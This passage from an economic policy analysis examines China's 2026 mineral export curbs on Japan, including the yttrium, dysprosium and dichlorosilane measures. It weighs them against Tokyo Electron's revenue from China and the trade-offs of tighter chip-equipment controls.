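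The watch list makes trade with the companies on it slower and less certain. Exporters cannot use general licences for these companies and must submit a risk assessment and a written promise that the goods will not help Japan's military. The usual time limit for reviewing applications does not apply, so MOFCOM can leave one undecided indefinitely. A listed company can ask to be removed if it cooperates with checks on how it uses the goods.

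In June China added the National Institute for Defense Studies, state weapons laboratories and several Mitsubishi subsidiaries to its control list, according to China Daily's *China tightens dual-use export controls on Japanese entities* (2026). The February watch list reached further into civilian industry and included the carmaker Subaru and the electronics company TDK, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Commerce adopted export control concern list including 20 Japanese entities*.

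Neither June list includes Tokyo Electron, Nikon, Canon, Screen, Lasertec or Advantest. Beijing may have left them out because it saw no strong military connection, but it also had a commercial reason to do so, since cutting them off from Chinese materials could delay deliveries to Chinese fabs.

### What stopped and what kept moving

The effect on supplies varied widely by mineral. Kyodo's review of Chinese trade data, reported in Japan Today's *China has stalled Japan-bound exports of various critical minerals*, found that China had exported no dysprosium, terbium, molybdenum powder, or unalloyed yttrium and scandium to Japan since January 2026. Exports of some tungsten products had also stopped, and China shipped none of certain gallium products from January to April. Exports of germanium and graphite had barely changed by early July.

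Japanese customs figures are slightly less stark. Imports of dysprosium raw materials from all countries fell 82% in the first half of the year, to 13 tonnes, according to Global Times' *Japan's H1 dysprosium raw mineral imports plunge 82%* (2026), which cites Nikkei and Japan's finance ministry. The figures show no deliveries from China in January, February, May or June, which implies that some arrived in March or April. Differences in customs categories or shipping dates could explain the gap.

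By August graphite was falling too. China Economic Review's *Japan's rare earth imports see continued decline as China's trade limits continue* (2026) reports the following changes in Chinese exports to Japan from a year earlier:

| Product | Change, August 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| Rare earth magnets | −17.1% |
| Rare earth metals | −11.2% |
| Rare earth compounds | −48% |
| Natural flake graphite | −36.5% |
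| Other natural graphite | −77.1% |
| Unwrought tungsten | −94.7% |

Magnet exports had fallen 52.2% in July, so the smaller August drop was an improvement. One month's graphite figures could also reflect ordinary changes in demand, though the near-total loss of tungsten is harder to explain that way.

The Straits Times described the curbs as well short of a blanket ban and less severe than those of 2010. Light rare earths, which China's export controls do not cover, continued to move without major disruption. Japanese tungsten companies compensated partly by recycling. Mitsubishi Materials obtained about 70% of its feedstock from scrap. Sumitomo Electric's chairman, Masayoshi Matsumoto, nevertheless warned that being shut out by China would cause problems for Japanese manufacturing.

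### Dichlorosilane and yttrium

Two of the 2026 disputes directly affect the chip industry. The first concerns dichlorosilane, a gas that chipmakers use to lay down thin films containing silicon. Since 8 September, Chinese importers of the Japanese gas have had to pay customs deposits of up to 99.2%, according to ABC News' *Japan protests as China slaps new measures against exports* (2026). The measure covers exporters including Shin-Etsu Chemical and Denal Silane.

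Beijing says Japanese companies sold the gas at unfairly low prices and harmed Chinese producers. The deposits are provisional, pending a final ruling. Japan is the leading producer of the ultrapure gas that chip factories need, so the measure also raises costs for Chinese chipmakers. The timing suggests political pressure, but the anti-dumping case could also have commercial merit. Kihara protested and promised to "respond appropriately".

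Yttrium is a more serious problem. Toolmakers coat parts inside etching machines with yttrium compounds to protect them from plasma, the electrically charged gas that does the etching. Without the coating, the plasma would wear the parts away and particles from them would fall on the wafer. Yttrium coatings also protect jet engine blades from heat.

China exported 18 tonnes of yttrium oxide to Japan from January to September 2026, down from 887 tonnes a year earlier. Its worldwide exports fell only 26%, to 934 tonnes, according to 俄羅斯衛星通訊社's *中國1至9月稀土釔對日出口驟減98%* (2026), a report by the Russian agency Sputnik based on Kyodo. Exports to everyone except Japan therefore rose from about 375 tonnes to 916. Part of that increase was a recovery from the disruption of 2025, but a general shortage in China cannot explain the drop in exports to Japan.

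Japan found some yttrium elsewhere, but its total imports still fell by about 70%, to 294 tonnes, and in September it paid 64 times the previous year's price, according to 王 (2026), in *比中国贵125倍！欧洲日本百万美元难买氧化钇*. The article, from the Chinese news site Guancha, also cites European prices of about $1.15 million a tonne in November, against $9,144 in China.

On 20 October the Financial Times reported warnings from Japanese officials and trading executives that yttrium shortages could disrupt car, defence and chip production within months. EconoTimes' *China Defends Japan Export Curbs Amid Yttrium Shortage Warning* (2026) adds that the warning assumed supplies would not improve and manufacturers would not find alternatives. Kihara denied that Japan was about to run out. Tokyo keeps its stockpile figures secret, so outsiders cannot verify either claim.

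Factories had not stopped by mid-November. The memory maker Kioxia and the engine-parts supplier IHI both said that production was unaffected. But Mitsui Kinzoku, which makes coating materials for chipmaking equipment, was already short of yttrium. It had opened a sales office in Shenyang in April, planning to process Chinese yttrium in Japan and sell the product back to China. In August its president said it had no yttrium to spare for those exports, so China's restrictions had also reduced supplies to its own chip industry.

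Japan has asked Washington for help, and the Trump administration has urged China to sell more yttrium to both Japan and the United States. China has given American buyers more formal relief. On 24 November, MOFCOM extended until 27 January 2027 the suspension of its 2024 ban on gallium, germanium and antimony exports to the United States, according to Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026). The separate ban on exports to American military users remains, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026). Beijing has announced no comparable suspension for Japan.

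### Detentions of Japanese staff

Chinese customs officers detained two Japanese employees of the Fuji Electric group in the port city of Dalian on 18 and 25 May 2026. Kihara said they were suspected of smuggling goods that China bans from import or export. Sources told Kyodo that the two had allegedly tried to export processed rare earth products under a category the controls don't cover, according to Sputnik. Fuji Electric declined to comment, and China's foreign ministry said the authorities had acted lawfully.

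The case against the two Japanese detained in China concerns export controls. *2 Japanese held in China over alleged rare earths smuggling* (Lin, 2026) reports that at least one of them was not suspected of spying. It may have been an ordinary customs investigation, but a classification error could now endanger the employee who signs the paperwork. *Fuji Electric-linked arrests expose rare earth compliance risks for Japanese tech firms* (Chiang, 2026) reports new compliance concerns among Japanese manufacturers in China.

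In the best-known recent espionage case, Chinese authorities detained an employee of the drugmaker Astellas in Beijing in March 2023, and a court sentenced him to three and a half years in prison in July 2025. China widened its anti-espionage law in July 2023 to cover documents and data related to national security, without clearly defining them. Engineers who service machines in Chinese fabs handle sensitive technical information, so their employers have reason to worry. But no public evidence connects the Astellas case, or any other detention of a Japanese citizen, to chip controls.

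### Whether restraint protected Japan

The 2026 measures make the threats Bloomberg reported in 2024 more believable. Toyota had warned of a mineral cut-off, and China has now shown that it can reduce Japan's supplies for a year while selling to other countries. CSIS calls the restrictions a "warning shot" to governments that might support Taiwan. Japanese officials can reasonably conclude that China could do the same over chipmaking equipment, especially since China cut off American buyers within a day of new chip controls in 2024.

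The same events weaken the case for restraint on chip controls. Japan let its companies keep servicing Chinese fabs and did not name Chinese firms in its equipment rules, but it still lost mineral supplies because of a dispute over Taiwan.

These readings are compatible, because restraint might prevent one kind of retaliation without preventing another. It is unclear whether China would have punished Japan specifically for stricter chip controls. When Japan tightened its control list in 2023, 2024 and 2025, China did not clearly respond with a mineral restriction aimed only at Japan. Either Beijing was bluffing or Japan's controls were not strict enough to provoke it. A Japanese ban on servicing chip equipment would test which explanation is right.

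China could escalate further by blocking germanium and light rare earths, tightening its graphite restrictions, or putting toolmakers on its control list. But Japan has already lost most of its Chinese yttrium and has begun paying for substitutes, so a threat to withhold yttrium is weaker than it was in 2024.

Continued restraint on chip equipment also offers Tokyo no obvious way to end the present curbs. Beijing has demanded that Takaichi retract her remarks on Taiwan and has not publicly made chip equipment a condition for lifting them. She shook hands with Xi at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen in November 2026 but left China on 19 November without formal talks, according to Japan Today's *Takaichi leaves China without summit with Xi on APEC sidelines*.

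## What trade figures and economic estimates show

Japan's sales of chipmaking equipment to China grew after Tokyo began to control exports. Tokyo Electron's sales there nearly doubled in two years, from ¥527 billion in the year to March 2023 to ¥1,015 billion in the year to March 2025. Tighter controls would put some of that revenue at risk. They might also prompt China to withhold minerals that are cheap but hard for Japanese factories to do without.

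### Tokyo Electron's revenue from China

The annual figures come from Tokyo Electron's securities report for the year to March 2023 and its report for the year to March 2025. The company assigns sales to countries by the customer's location.

| Year to March | Sales to China (¥ billion) | Sales elsewhere (¥ billion) | China's share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2022 | 566 | 1,438 | 28.3% |
| 2023 | 527 | 1,682 | 23.9% |
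| 2024 | 813 | 1,017 | 44.4% |
| 2025 | 1,015 | 1,417 | 41.7% |

China's share of sales jumped in the year to March 2024 partly because sales outside China fell by 40%, with sales to Taiwan down by more than half. If sales outside China had held steady, the same Chinese orders would have made up about 33% of the total.

The share has since fallen. Tokyo Electron put it at 34.3% for January to March 2025 in its *TOELY Q4 2025 Earnings Call*, down 8.4 percentage points from the previous quarter. The company said that some shipments had moved forward into that previous quarter and that investment by "emerging customers" had peaked. A year later the share was 27%, compared with a high of 50% in the second quarter of 2024, according to Nikkei figures reported by the Chinese technology outlet 芯智讯 (2026) in *国产化率四年翻倍，日本半导体设备巨头在华“失速”*.

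Other Japanese suppliers are losing Chinese business too. *China's chip-equipment push starts to weigh on Japanese suppliers* (Wang, 2026) reported that five of them, including Tokyo Electron, sold 12% less to China in the year to March 2026 than the year before. Their combined sales there were ¥1.47 trillion, according to 芯智讯. For Tokyo Electron, Screen and Kokusai, which make wafer-processing machines, the fall was 20%. If Tokyo Electron's own sales to China fell at that rate, they came to about ¥810 billion.

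China's spending on chip equipment barely changed, from $49.6 billion in 2024 to $49.3 billion in 2025, but its own toolmakers took a larger share. 芯智讯 cites an estimate by the research firm MIR that Chinese companies supplied 21% of the country's wafer-processing equipment by value in 2025, up from 10% in 2021. In etching, one of Tokyo Electron's main businesses, their share rose from 10% to 37%. Japan's restraint has therefore not secured its companies' position in China, though it may have slowed their decline, since a full cut-off would give Chinese fabs even more reason to buy locally.

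Tokyo Electron could also absorb the loss of Chinese orders more easily than in 2024. On 30 October 2026 it forecast that annual operating profit would rise 87% to ¥1.17 trillion on demand from the AI boom (Reuters, *Tokyo Electron sees robust profit growth amid jitters over AI returns*, 2026). It also announced a ¥150 billion share buyback (Chiang, *TEL sees 90% profit surge as AI chip demand stays strong*, 2026). With demand this strong, the company could probably sell other customers some of the machines that China did not buy. That would be harder in a downturn like the one in 2023.

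China and Hong Kong bought $5.8 billion, or 30%, of Japan's $19 billion in chipmaking equipment exports in 2022, according to customs data in *The Trade Effects of Export Control Regulations in Japan*, by Hayakawa, Kimura and Yamanouchi. Chipmaking equipment was Japan's second-largest export that year among more than 5,600 product categories and made up 5% of its total exports.

### How much of it tighter controls would reach

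Much of the equipment Tokyo Electron sells in China is used to make older kinds of chip, which the American controls mostly don't cover. The company said in its *TOELY Q4 2024 Earnings Call* that China's share of its sales had passed 40% because Chinese customers were investing heavily in "mature nodes", meaning older production processes. The Chinese total also includes sales to foreign-owned fabs in China, most of which the MATCH Act would exempt.

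The revenue at risk comes from advanced fabs and restricted companies such as SMIC and CXMT. Tokyo Electron does not report sales to either group, so outsiders can only guess at the amount. It could be large, because companies like SMIC also make older chips, and a rule that covered whole companies would restrict some orders for equipment to make those chips.

The revenue lost to a servicing ban is slightly easier to estimate. Tokyo Electron earned ¥538 billion worldwide from spare parts, maintenance, upgrades and used machines in the year to March 2025, or 22% of its sales. It does not report this revenue by country, but if China's share matched its share of total sales, the Chinese portion would be about ¥225 billion. That is probably too high, since many of the machines in China are recent purchases and owners of older machines elsewhere also need parts. The loss would be smaller still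 because a ban would cover only restricted fabs. But a fab that cannot get its machines repaired has little reason to buy more from the same supplier, so the company would also lose some new sales.

### What happened to exports after July 2023

Hayakawa and colleagues tested whether Japan's 23-item rule reduced trade, using monthly data on Japanese exports to 151 destinations from January 2021 to December 2023. To separate the rule's effect from swings in the chip market, they simultaneously compared exports to China with exports to the 42 countries for which METI accepts blanket licences, and chipmaking equipment with 27 similar kinds of machinery that the rule does not cover.

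The model controls for fixed differences between products in each country, monthly changes that affect a product everywhere, and monthly changes that affect all of a country's purchases. This leaves the change specific to chipmaking equipment going to China. The model also includes a separate term for the American controls of October 2022.

From August 2023, after the rule took effect, exports to China were about 75% higher than the comparison predicts. This figure comes from a coefficient of 0.562 in a logarithmic model (*e* raised to the power 0.562 is about 1.75). The standard error of 0.161 gives a 95% range of roughly 28% to 140%, so the increase is clear but its size is uncertain. Two other versions of the model, which allow for seasonal patterns and for trends in each country's demand, gave 70% and 78%. Between the rule's announcement and its start, from April to July 2023, exports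 were about 21% higher than predicted, though the statistical evidence is weaker.

Part of the gap comes from a fall in exports to the 42 blanket-licence countries after March 2023, mainly because Taiwan bought less. That fall makes exports to China look stronger by comparison, even if Chinese purchases stay flat, so the estimate does not show that the rule caused Japan to sell 75% more. Tokyo Electron's accounts show the same slump in Taiwan, but also a large rise in the yen value of sales to China, so weak demand elsewhere cannot explain the whole gap.

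The more serious problem is that customs categories are much broader than the rule. Japan's export statistics put all chipmaking machines under a single code. METI controls only 22 items within that code, which also contains many older tools for which the rule requires no individual licence. The total could therefore have risen even if exports of every controlled machine had dropped to zero.

Hayakawa and colleagues also examined Chinese import statistics, which divide the same equipment into ten codes, and found one clear fall. Imports from Japan of physical vapour deposition tools, which coat a wafer by vaporising a solid material and letting it settle, were about 65% lower than predicted after the rule took effect (coefficient −1.043). The result held in all three versions of the model, but in two of them the fall had begun before July 2023, so the rule may not be the only cause.

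Imports of one type of lithography machine rose to about five times the predicted level. The paper suggests that these were older models not covered by the rule, which Chinese factories use to make power chips for electric cars. Inspection equipment is a clearer example of the same pattern. The only inspection equipment on Japan's control list checks masks for extreme ultraviolet lithography, and since 2019 China has been unable to import the lithography machines that use those masks. Yet Japanese exports of inspection equipment to China roughly doubled relative to the paper's comparison, probably because of growth in uncontrolled types, according to the paper.

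Chinese stockpiling is another likely cause, although the study does not discuss it. A fab that expects stricter rules has good reason to buy machines early, including uncontrolled ones that a later rule might cover. The rise before July 2023 fits that motive, as does the increase in advance payments held by Tokyo Electron, excluding its subsidiaries, from ¥84 billion to ¥267 billion over the year to March 2023. However, the accounts do not show which customers paid. If stockpiling was important, some purchases made in 2023 and 2024 replaced later ones, which would partly explain the recent decline in sales.

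The data end five months after the rule began, so the study does not show how long the increase lasted, but its findings make it hard to argue that Japan's first round of controls cost the industry much. Hayakawa and colleagues also cite earlier work by Hayakawa, which found that American and Dutch equipment exports to China fell after the American controls while Japan's did not. American toolmakers had complained about this difference.

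None of these figures and estimates predict the effect of a servicing ban or of a presumption of denial for SMIC. Those measures would apply to customers, who could not avoid them by choosing older machines.

### How much Japan depends on Chinese minerals

Japan bought 63% of its imported rare earth metals from China in 2024, or about 5,200 tonnes, according to CSIS. Vietnam supplied another 32%, but it may not be a fully independent source because the Vietnamese and Chinese industries are closely linked. In 2022 China imported all the rare earth oxides Vietnam produced. The Japanese company Shin-Etsu refines rare earths and makes magnets in northern Vietnam, but CSIS could not tell whether its plant depends on Chinese raw material.

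The 63% figure is also an average across metals with very different risks. Shipments of light rare earths continued in 2026, while supplies of dysprosium, terbium and yttrium collapsed.

Press reports give conflicting figures for Japan's dependence on Chinese gallium, germanium and graphite. China's share of world production is a rough guide to the risk. China makes nearly all newly produced gallium and most natural graphite, and is the largest producer of germanium. For gallium, this share overstates Japan's risk because Japan recovers a lot of the metal from scrap. The risk can be greater than the share suggests where a factory has approved only one supplier's grade, which is common for battery graphite.

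Import values are a poor measure of what a cut-off would cost. China shipped 887 tonnes of yttrium oxide to Japan in the first nine months of 2025, worth about $8 million (¥1.3 billion) at the Chinese price of November 2026. Replacing the 869 tonnes that Japan lost in the same months of 2026 would cost about $1 billion (nearly ¥160 billion) at the European price, if someone has the yttrium to sell. If nobody does, the loss is the output of the factories that stop, including car plants that cannot ship a car because one magnet is missing.

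An estimate of that loss therefore depends on assumptions about which minerals China cuts off, for how long, how much stock companies hold, and how many products can do without the missing part. Losses grow faster than the length of the stoppage, because most factories can get through a month on their inventories but very few could get through a year.

### A break-even comparison

Tokyo Electron's China sales of ¥1,015 billion equal a little under 0.2% of Japan's annual output of more than ¥600 trillion. A mineral cut-off that reduced output by 0.2% for a year would therefore cost more than the company's entire Chinese revenue. This comparison overstates the commercial loss from tighter controls, because no proposal would end all of those sales and because sales include the cost of parts and materials, some of them imported, while output counts only value added.

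Tokyo Electron earned ¥29 before tax on every ¥100 of sales in the year to March 2025, so its China business made a pre-tax profit of about ¥295 billion if margins there matched the company average. If tighter controls removed a quarter of that profit, the company would lose about ¥74 billion a year. If the controls also raised the chance of a Chinese mineral cut-off in that year by ten percentage points, a cut-off costing Japan ¥740 billion would add an equal ¥74 billion to the country's expected losses.

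| Added chance of a cut-off | Break-even loss if a quarter of China profit goes | Break-even loss if all of it goes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 percentage point | ¥7.4 trillion | ¥29.5 trillion |
| 10 percentage points | ¥0.74 trillion | ¥2.9 trillion |
| 50 percentage points | ¥0.15 trillion | ¥0.59 trillion |

A government deciding whether to tighten controls would add lost equipment sales to the expected loss from a mineral cut-off, then weigh the total against the security benefit and the consequences of refusing Washington. The table shows only when the mineral risk outweighs the risk to equipment sales.

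Lost equipment profit is the larger cost of tightening controls below the break-even figure, and lost mineral supplies are the larger cost above it. Restraint avoids both costs, so it can be worthwhile even if a mineral cut-off would do less damage than the table shows.

The estimated loss depends most on how much tighter chip controls would raise the probability of China cutting off mineral exports to Japan, which nobody knows. China's record is of little help in estimating this, because its present curbs on Japan arose from the dispute over Taiwan, not from chip controls. The loss from a further cut-off would include only the minerals that still reach Japan.

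Profit excludes wages and suppliers' earnings, which a full account would include on both sides. Tokyo Electron's shareholders and staff would bear much of the cost of lost orders, while carmakers and their workers would bear much of the cost of magnet shortages.

### Stockpiles, recycling and new suppliers

Stockpiles delay losses, so they would help most in a short cut-off like that of 2010 and much less in one that has lasted a year, as the present one nearly has. Tokyo keeps its holdings secret, so outside economists have to guess when shortages would begin. Tokyo may prefer secrecy because Beijing has to guess too.

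Recycling works best where scrap is plentiful and clean, as with tungsten tools. It is slower for rare earth magnets, which are scattered in small amounts through cars and appliances that people keep for years.

New mines and refineries would reduce the danger for longer. According to CSIS, the state agency JOGMEC helps finance projects abroad on condition that part of the output goes to Japanese companies, usually in proportion to its stake. Japan's investment in Lynas eventually brought in new supplies, but other projects have disappointed. The Dong Pao mine in Vietnam, a joint venture involving Toyota Tsusho and Sojitz, has one of the world's largest deposits but has struggled to produce consistently.

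Japan also planned to begin test mining for rare earths in January 2026 near Minamitori Island in the Pacific, at a depth of about 6,000 metres. Commercial output from that depth would come too late to affect how Japan responds to the MATCH Act.
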